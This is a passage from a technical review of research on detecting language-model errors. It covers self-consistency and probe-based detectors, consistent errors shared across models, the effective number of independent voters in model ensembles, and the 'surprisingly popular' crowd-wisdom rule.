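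The probe's result is more informative. Hidden states can differ even when the samples don't, so the selection doesn't determine the probe's score. That score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on SciQ, and by 0.06 to 0.14 across all eight combinations of model and dataset. Having fewer consistent errors to learn from can't explain the drop, because the number of training examples was matched. A plausible explanation is that the probe partly detects the model's confidence, which helps with varying errors but is useless or misleading with consistent ones. The remaining 0.79 would then come from something other than confidence.

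*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this reading with an analysis of models' internal mechanisms. It concludes that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Detection works when a false answer is unconnected to what the model knows about the subject. It is less reliable when the false answer comes from the same recall process as a true one, which happens more often with popular subjects. A learned misconception is presumably such an error.

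Hidden states can also add little to a detector that already makes good use of a model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined information from a model's outputs into one strong detector, then added hidden states. AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. Those tests did not isolate consistent errors, where output signals are weakest and hidden states have the most room to help. Tan and colleagues' probe, like Cho and colleagues' probes, also needed labelled answers, preferably from the same subject. Adding a probe on a second model gave better results.

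### Self-agreement on hard questions

SciQ and TriviaQA mostly test recall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on overlapping sets of questions, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1, and collected 265,000 samples in total.

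Ding measured the rank correlation between self-agreement and whether the majority answer was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match. Across all twelve comparisons, the correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, the largest model had the highest self-agreement and the lowest correlation. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

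| Model on GPQA | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong | Share of all errors with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini (second row) answered the same questions with about the same accuracy, but far more of GPT-4.1's errors had high agreement. Almost half of the GPT-4.1 answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

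The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions and recorded the versions. Average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1, at 0.89 compared with 0.82 for the other model, and both models got 48% right. The difference in correlation was too small to be reliable with only 48 questions.

Many of the errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it, with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of samples correct. Because the prompts differed, random sampling can't explain these errors. Ding notes that a minority of the questions appear ambiguous or wrongly keyed, so some of the 28% may not be model errors.

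A preference for certain option positions explains another part. On 48 questions, Ding kept the content of the options and shuffled their order twice. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Much of the agreement on a letter therefore came from the option's position rather than its content. Reordering can't reveal errors on the 56% of questions where GPT-4.1 gave the same content every time, and some of those answers are wrong.

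Multiple choice also limits what any confidence signal can achieve, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. With accuracy a and a chance rate c, the model knows the answer to a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the questions. The highest possible AUROC is then

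K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA right, which implies that it knew 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of those it got right. Self-agreement scored 0.605 at detecting its errors, which looks less weak against the ceiling of 0.735 than against 1.

Low self-agreement scores on GPQA also affect majority voting. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a majority vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the 198 GPQA Diamond problems for a small Qwen model, and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it helped a great deal on a few problems.

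Ding also ran a smaller check on three models newer than GPT-4.1 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The same error rate was 43% for Haiku and 20% for Sonnet. These rates probably overstate the problem in normal use. Opus got only 58% of the 48 questions right, whereas Althoubi measured 69.5% on the full GPQA Diamond set for Qwen3-32B, an older open model, with its reasoning mode on. Either the 48 questions were unusually hard or the set-up lowered the Claude models' scores. Sonnet got 63% right, only about two questions more than Opus.

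### What reasoning changes

Most frontier models now reason at length before answering, but Ding's main study did not cover models trained to do so. Althoubi used Qwen3 to isolate the effect of reasoning, because its reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five sets of mathematics and science questions, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6.

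Althoubi measured how often two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If six of eight samples are wrong, and five of them say 12 while one says 7, then 10 of the 15 pairs match, and the score is 0.67. Reasoning raised the average score in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 0.38 to 0.51. The score also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. This check matters because reasoning improves accuracy, so the questions a model still gets wrong are harder, which could by itself have raised the score. Several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own, so the argument depends on all of them being in the same direction.

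Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Self-agreement remained a useful signal, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96, but it was slightly worse with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC dropped from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets combined. These scores are far above Tan and colleagues' 0.46 because they cover every error, including the many that vary from sample to sample.

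Althoubi's score does not count consistent errors, because two wrong samples can match while other samples are right. It does show that when a model thinks for longer, its remaining wrong answers are more likely to match. The weights were the same in both modes, so this effect has a different cause from the one conjectured for post-training.

### False claims inside long answers

The studies so far concern short answers. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy on claims within longer texts and found that it was lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. These follow-on claims were also more common, with 10,900 across four Qwen3 models compared with 2,858 first false claims. For the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy averaged 0.167 nats on follow-on claims and 0.255 nats on first false claims.

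To score a claim, Chakrabarti took 25 other responses to the same prompt and classified each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim's score was the entropy across those three groups. The entropy is zero if all 25 responses support the claim, but it is also zero if none of them mentions it. An invented detail that appears in only one response would therefore look as safe as a fact that appears in all of them. SelfCheckGPT would give the invented detail a high suspicion score, because no sample supports it.

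The low scores on follow-on claims could thus arise because the model repeats those claims across responses or because the claims are so specific that other responses never address them. The 25 responses also started from the prompt rather than from the first false claim, so the test doesn't directly show that one false claim makes the next more predictable. A separate measurement shows that false claims cluster. In responses from the 8-billion-parameter model that contained both true and false claims, a claim was false 50% of the time when the previous claim was false and 29% of the time when it was true.

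Chakrabarti also compared false claims only with other false claims and did not set out to rank detectors, so the 28–34% drop in entropy can't be converted into a number of missed errors. The experiment is good evidence that this version of semantic entropy weakens after the first mistake, but it provides only weak evidence about how often models consistently repeat a false claim in long answers.

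### Unanimous errors on financial questions

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) provides the clearest count of consistent errors in recent models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions themselves, rather than judging other models' answers as the title suggests. The study used 200 questions from each of two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, 200 from an exam for market technicians, and 200 from FinQA, which requires calculations from company tables. Professional exams should have more reliable answer keys than most benchmarks.

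The researchers made three variants of each question and compared the four answers, rather than sampling the same prompt again. They did this for up to ten kinds of change, including paraphrase, translation, reordered options and added irrelevant text. Their consistency score is 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum, and they called an error consistent if it scored 0.8 or above. For multiple choice, this means all four answers must match, because a three-to-one split scores only 0.59.

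Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 were consistent, or 60%. The share varied by type of question:

| Questions | Wrong answers | Consistent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered Financial Analyst, level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| Chartered Financial Analyst, level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| Market technician exam | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

These errors persisted through rewording, so they are probably more stable than errors that persist only through resampling. However, Zhang and colleagues count each combination of question, type of change and test configuration separately, and there were six configurations. The 1,213 errors therefore come from at most 800 questions, and a single misconception could account for dozens of them.

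The paper's second headline figure is that 77.7% of the consistent errors, or 942, had literally identical answers in every variant. The three multiple-choice exam sets contain exactly 942 consistent errors, and FinQA, which has free-form numerical answers, contains the other 271. The most likely explanation is that every consistent multiple-choice error had the same answer in every variant, and that the comparison never registered two free-form answers as identical. If so, 77.7% is just the multiple-choice share of the consistent errors.

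Agreement was still useful. Answers below the threshold were wrong 34% of the time, and answers above it 5.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% overall. Accepting only consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third while keeping 90% of the answers. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to perfect consistency hardly helped, reducing consistent errors from 5.24% to 5.05% of all answers.

Choosing a more consistent model may not help either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a different kind of consistency. Each model produced something meant to have a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judged whether it did. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-confirmed set, even after the researchers controlled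 for benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result doesn't support using consistency to choose a safe model.

### The recall limit

The share of consistent errors sets a ceiling on recall, the proportion of all errors that a check catches. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and 40 are fully consistent. A check that flags an answer only when its samples disagree can catch at most the other 60. In general, if c is the consistent share and r is the proportion of varying errors that the check flags, then

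recall = (1 − c) × r

If the check flags 80% of the varying errors, it catches 48 of the 100 errors. Drawing more samples pushes that share towards 100%, but also creates false alarms. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.99, at least one of 100 samples will disagree with it 63% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

On Zhang and colleagues' financial questions, 60% of the errors were consistent (c = 0.60), so flagging inconsistent answers caught the other 40%. Flagging caught 52% of the errors on the first-level analyst questions and only 17% on FinQA.

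The same arithmetic explains why published scores for one detector differ so much. For a fixed set of right answers, AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so the overall score is an average of the scores on varying and consistent errors, weighted by how common each type is. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on consistent ones. With the same model and detector, the overall score would be 0.84 if 10% of the errors were consistent, 0.71 if 40% were, and 0.63 if 60% were.

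A user can't estimate c from agreement alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. At their rates, about 8,970 of 10,000 answers would pass the filter, and about 520 of those would be wrong. A random sample of 200 passing answers would contain about 12 errors. That is enough to distinguish a 6% error rate from 1%, but not from 4%.

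## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Sampling one model again cannot expose a mistake it makes every time, so users often ask several different models. This helps only if the models fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers. Their errors coincide far more often than independent errors would. Published figures for the overlap range from about 10% to more than 60%, mostly because researchers measure it in different ways.

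### Counting independent voters

To measure the correlation between two models' errors, score each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, and compare the scores across questions. Suppose each model gets 20% of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. With a correlation of r, the share is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

This is 8.8% when r is 0.3, and 20% when r is 1 and the models always fail together.

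The correlation also limits what a group gains from its size. Take n models with the same error rate e and the same correlation r between every pair. The share of models that are wrong varies from question to question, with variance

e(1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent models, the variance would be e(1 − e) / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

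m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

So 25 voters with a correlation of 0.3 count as 25 / 8.2, or about three. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of such voters can count as more than 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

Several recent studies report errors so strongly correlated that a group of models provides far fewer independent judgments than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Its main panel was five small open models with two prompts each, and another consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026)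 covers Fermi problems, which call for rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

| Study | Voters | Average correlation | Effective voters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
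| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 draws from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because every sensible forecast misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

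On the Fermi problems, draws from a single model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them count as only 1.1 voters. The draws were still independent samples on any one question, scattered around the model's typical estimate. They correlated across questions because that estimate was too high or too low, and every draw shared its error. Using many models instead of one raised the ceiling from 1.1 voters to 1.7.

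### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes equal error rates and equal correlations, and neither assumption holds exactly. The differences in correlation seem to matter little. Correlations between the nine judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a calculation that allows for this gave 2.16 effective voters instead of 2.18. More seriously, the formula describes the variance of an average and, as Hossain and colleagues point out, does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

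Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated that accuracy for true-or-false questions under one particular theory of errors. Each model gets a score on each question, made up of a part that all models share and a private part, and it errs if the score falls below a threshold. Adding models averages out the private parts but not the shared one. As the group grows, its error rate approaches

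Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and ρ is the correlation between the scores (which is generally higher than the correlation between the errors themselves). If each model errs 30% of the time and ρ is 0.3, an unlimited number of models is still wrong 17% of the time. At a ρ of 0.6 the figure is 25%. Only when ρ is zero does the error rate fall to zero, as in Condorcet's theorem.

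Other patterns of error can change how often the majority is wrong, even with the same correlations. Imagine three models and four equally common kinds of question. In the first case, all three models fail on one kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the others. In the second case, no model fails on one kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, so every correlation is zero and the formula gives three effective voters. But the majority is wrong on 25% of questions in the first case and 75% in the second.

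Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together. This matters because a system that picks one of the models' answers will be wrong whenever they all are. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the rate calculated from their pairwise correlations was 2.1%. However, the best model scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for current models on this test, so grading errors may account for some of the 17.

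*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a similar excess of shared errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% that independence would imply. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%.

### Measuring shared wrong answers

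Error correlation measures whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Whether the wrong answers match matters more to a user who treats agreement as evidence, because two different answers would at least alert the user to a problem.

Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on 9.6% of them. They concluded that these errors are often specific to one model, so they added a probe on a second model. The overlap is low partly because it excludes questions where Llama settles on a different wrong answer or gives the same wrong answer only some of the time. The figure also doesn't show that the two models' errors are independent. If Llama made consistent errors on 5% of all questions, for example, and the errors were independent,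 the overlap would be at most 5%, less than the observed 9.6%.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about voting rules, found much more overlap in mathematics. It used 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and 200 samples per problem. On 53% of the questions that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. This is unlikely to be luck, since the answers are free-form and there are practically unlimited wrong ones. But the 53% is based on few questions, because each model's most common answer was wrong on only 5 to 33 of the 128 problems.

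Ding compared GPT-4.1's majority answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 also matched Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of their 14 shared errors and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Some of these matches could occur because the models prefer certain letters. To test this, Ding repeatedly reshuffled the wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often each model picks each letter but breaks the link to particular questions. The reshuffled answers produced only about five matches for Haiku, five for Sonnet and three for Opus. Chance would produce at least as many matches as Ding observed 0.3% of the time for Haiku, 0.5% for Sonnet and 7% for Opus, so the evidence for Opus is weak.

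Self-agreement on these shared errors was high, averaging at least 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for the Claude models. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of those six, they all chose D where the answer key lists B, which could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the key.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger samples, taken from the published answers on two leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

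| Study | Questions counted | What counts as overlap | Wrong answers available | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen makes a consistent error | Llama consistently repeats it | Unlimited | 9.6% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Several models err | They converge on one wrong answer | Practically unlimited | 53% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both err | Their majority answers match | 3 | 50–71% |
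| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | Two models both err | Their answers match | 2 to 9, usually 9 | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Two models both err | Their answers match | 3 | 60% |

These results can all be true of the same models. Suppose model A makes 100 consistent errors. Model B gets 55 of those questions right and 45 wrong. On 25 of the 45, B's most common answer is the same as A's, and on 10 of those 25, B gives it in every sample. The overlap is then 10 out of 100, or 10%, by Tan and colleagues' method, which includes the questions that B gets right. Comparing the models' most common answers on only the questions both get wrong gives 25 out of 45, or 56%.

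The number of wrong options explains much of the difference between the two leaderboards. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement above chance, gives (0.42 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.34, for HuggingFace and 0.40 for Helm. These adjusted figures are much closer together than the raw rates of 42% and 60%.

Random choice understates how often independent models would agree, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If three wrong options attract 80%, 10% and 10% of all errors, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time when both are wrong, which is more than the Helm average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates from all the other models how strongly each question draws errors towards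 one answer, and counts only the agreement beyond that. This correction is better for judging whether two models are unusually alike. But a user who wants a second opinion needs the uncorrected figure, because a shared mistake is equally misleading whether it comes from a tempting option or from shared training.

The answer format can affect whether models fail on the same questions. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions both as multiple choice and with the options removed. No question stumped every model in multiple choice, but 10 did without the options, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Lucky guesses help explain the difference. If 20 models each guess at random among four options, all 20 will be wrong only 0.3% of the time. Multiple choice can therefore hide questions that no model knows how to answer, while making matching wrong answers more common.

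### More capable models overlap more

Kim and colleagues also found that the overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Their estimates for Helm imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both err. For two models one standard deviation below average, the figure is about 52%. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

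Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses the models' probabilities. For each question they calculated the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own distribution. They averaged this over questions to get the observed agreement, and compared it with the agreement c expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

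similarity = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right with probability 0.64 and give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2² / 3, or 0.013, so the agreement expected by chance, c, is 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, the similarity is 0.28. A positive value can mean that the models fail on the same questions, that they choose the same wrong options, or both. Kim and colleagues' measure reflects only whether they choose the same wrong options.

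Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty seems to explain little of the rise. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to it.

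Newer models fit the pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each comparison had only two responses, so any two judges that were both wrong chose the same one. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between different versions of Gemini, but the correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07.

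Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than that of the six frontier models. But a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, even though their effective number of voters was only 1.4. Adding models that make independent errors helps only if those models are accurate enough.

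Some of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, both models give the true answer there, and they err independently on the rest. If each errs on 30% of the other questions, the measured correlation is 0.07. If each errs on 5%, it is 0.36, because a large share of the recorded errors are now correct answers that both models gave. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they report this for the panel of open models, whose 37% error rate makes their correlation the least sensitive to faulty keys. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole trend, since it also appears among models with moderate accuracy, but they make the highest correlations hard to interpret.

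### Agreement on random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from the comparison. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each with a random sequence of 32 characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice is correct, and nothing in the prompt favours one. Several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with scores of up to 0.35, and the same pairs tended to agree at temperatures 0 and 1.

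The score is Cohen's kappa. It has the same form as Goel and colleagues' measure but calculates expected agreement from how often each model chooses each letter. If two models choose all four letters equally often, they agree on 25% of prompts by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 means that they agree on 51%. If both choose B 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, they agree on 52% by chance, and that agreement gives a kappa of zero. A shared preference for one letter therefore cannot explain the result by itself, so the models must also respond to the strings in similar ways. For example, they might pick a letter that occurs in the string. If the characters come evenly from the 94 printable ones on a keyboard, about 75% of the strings contain a capital A, B, C or D. Repeating the experiment without those four characters would test this explanation.

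The experiment is good evidence that models share response habits, which can make them agree when they have no information about the answer. It is not evidence of shared false beliefs, because there is nothing to believe about a random string. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared inductive biases (built-in tendencies to favour some outputs over others) rather than shared knowledge. That is reasonable for random strings, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the overlap on real questions has the same cause. The habits themselves may come from similar training text.

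Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of real questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, and also rotated the answer options. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern followed the answer letters rather than the text of the options, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. This shows that a habit of picking certain letters can look like a shared gap in knowledge, although Ali did not measure whether two models choose the same wrong option. The MATH problems have no answer letters, so such a habit cannot explain why models converged on one wrong answer in 53% of the cases where several failed.

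## How can predictions of others' answers correct a mistaken majority?

A majority vote fails among people for much the same reason as among models. Many voters rely on the same misleading clue and so make the same mistake. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds its average predicted share.

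*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) illustrates the rule with one of the original questions, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington State. Respondents predicted on average that 89% would say yes, but only 68% did. Because "yes" was less popular than predicted, the rule picks "no", which is correct (the capital is Olympia). The predictions were too high because people who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and many who answered no also expected to be in a small minority.

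### Two possible worlds

The theory behind the rule treats a yes-or-no question as a choice between two possible worlds, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Everyone starts with the same prior, the probability of each world given common knowledge (for example, that Philadelphia is a large city). Each person then receives one private signal, a piece of evidence that is more common in one world than in the other. Within each world, one person's signal doesn't depend on anyone else's. The respondents know the prior and how common each signal would be in each world, but not which world they are in.

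Prelec and colleagues apply this to two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). They chose the numbers so that the votes and confidences are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
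| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes voters' confidence in yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in no | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average predicted yes share | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The Philadelphia column works like this:

1. A yes voter applies Bayes' rule to the prior and the private signal. The confidence in yes is (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3), which is 2/3.
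2. The yes voter therefore gives probability 2/3 to the world where 20/21 of people vote yes, and 1/3 to the world where 2/3 do. The predicted yes share is 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 6/7.
3. A no voter gives the same two worlds probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, and so predicts 5/7.
4. Two thirds of the respondents predict 6/7 and one third predict 5/7, so the average is 17/21, or 81%.
5. Only 67% actually vote yes. Yes falls short of its prediction, and the rule picks no.

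For Columbia, the same 67% is well above the average prediction of 42%, so the rule picks yes.

The rule works for any numbers that fit the model. People who vote for an answer have generally seen evidence that raised its probability, and such evidence is more common in the world where the answer is true. The correct answer therefore gets a larger share of votes in the actual world than it would in the other one. Respondents who are unsure which world is actual predict a share between the two, so they underestimate the correct answer's votes. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states this as a chain of inequalities. For Philadelphia, the chain runs from the yes share in the no world (67%), through the predictions of no voters (71%) and yes voters (86%), to the yes share in the yes world (95%). Yes therefore gets more votes than predicted if it is correct and fewer if it is not.

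Prelec and colleagues prove this for an infinitely large crowd in which not everyone votes for the correct answer. The respondents needn't be perfect reasoners. Suppose each one predicts the vote in whichever world seems more likely, instead of averaging over the two worlds. On the Philadelphia question, yes voters then predict that 20/21 of the crowd will vote yes, and no voters predict 2/3. The average prediction is 86%, and the rule still picks no.

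### Votes and confidences are not enough

The equal-distribution argument applies to crowds as well as to one model's samples. The votes and confidences are the same for the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, so any method that uses only these must get one of the questions wrong.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Take any set of votes and confidences and pick any answer you like. They show how to construct a prior and a set of signals that would have produced exactly those data if that answer were true:

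1. Divide each group's share of the respondents by the probability that the group gives to the chosen answer.
2. Add up the results. The prior probability of the chosen answer is 1 divided by this sum.
3. Each group's result divided by the sum is the overall probability of receiving that group's signal, and the confidences then determine everything else.

If the chosen answer is no, yes voters contribute (2/3) / (1/3) = 2 and no voters contribute (1/3) / (5/6) = 0.4. The prior probability of no is the reciprocal of their sum, 1/2.4 = 5/12, and the result is the Philadelphia question. If the chosen answer is yes, yes voters contribute (2/3) / (2/3) = 1 and no voters contribute (1/3) / (1/6) = 2. The sum is 3, so the prior probability of yes is 1/3, and the result is the Columbia question.

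The construction requires every respondent to assign the chosen answer a nonzero probability. In the ideal model, anyone who is certain must be right, so one such person would settle the question. Real people are often certain and wrong, so this exception is of little practical use. The theorem also concerns only a single question, so it doesn't cover methods that have extra information about how well each respondent did on earlier questions.

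*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) also concludes that people's beliefs about an answer are generally not enough to identify the correct one, even with infinitely many people, and that most of them may favour a wrong answer. Their beliefs about what the others believe resolve the ambiguity.

### How the rule fails

The guarantee requires that respondents have different evidence, that some of it bears on the truth, and that their predictions reflect how people would vote in the possible worlds.

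If all the respondents have the same evidence, they all vote the same way. Their answer's actual share is then 100%, and no predicted share can be higher, so the rule can never overturn a unanimous answer, even a wrong one.

Respondents can also disagree without knowing anything useful. Suppose nobody in the crowd has ever heard that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. They all know that Philadelphia is large, 90% vote yes, and 10% vote no because they suspect a trick question. The split would be 90–10 whichever city was the capital. Ideal respondents would predict exactly 90%, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Real predictions will miss slightly, and the direction of the miss decides the outcome:

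| Yes voters predict | No voters predict | Average | Actual | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% yes | 60% yes | 88.8% | 90% | Yes (wrong) |
| 95% yes | 60% yes | 91.5% | 90% | No (right by luck) |

Misleading evidence can make the rule reject a correct majority. Suppose respondents are asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and 20% have read a false claim that the capital is Charleston, which they believe few others know. They vote no but predict that 85% will vote yes. The other 80% vote yes and predict 95%. The average prediction is 93%, so yes is less popular than predicted, and the rule selects the misinformed minority's answer. Believers in a conspiracy theory might answer in the same way. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec acknowledges that minorities can be badly wrong, and says that the method suits the many situations where people who know more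 can predict the answers of people who know less. Prelec and colleagues accordingly claim only that the method gives the best answer in light of the available evidence.

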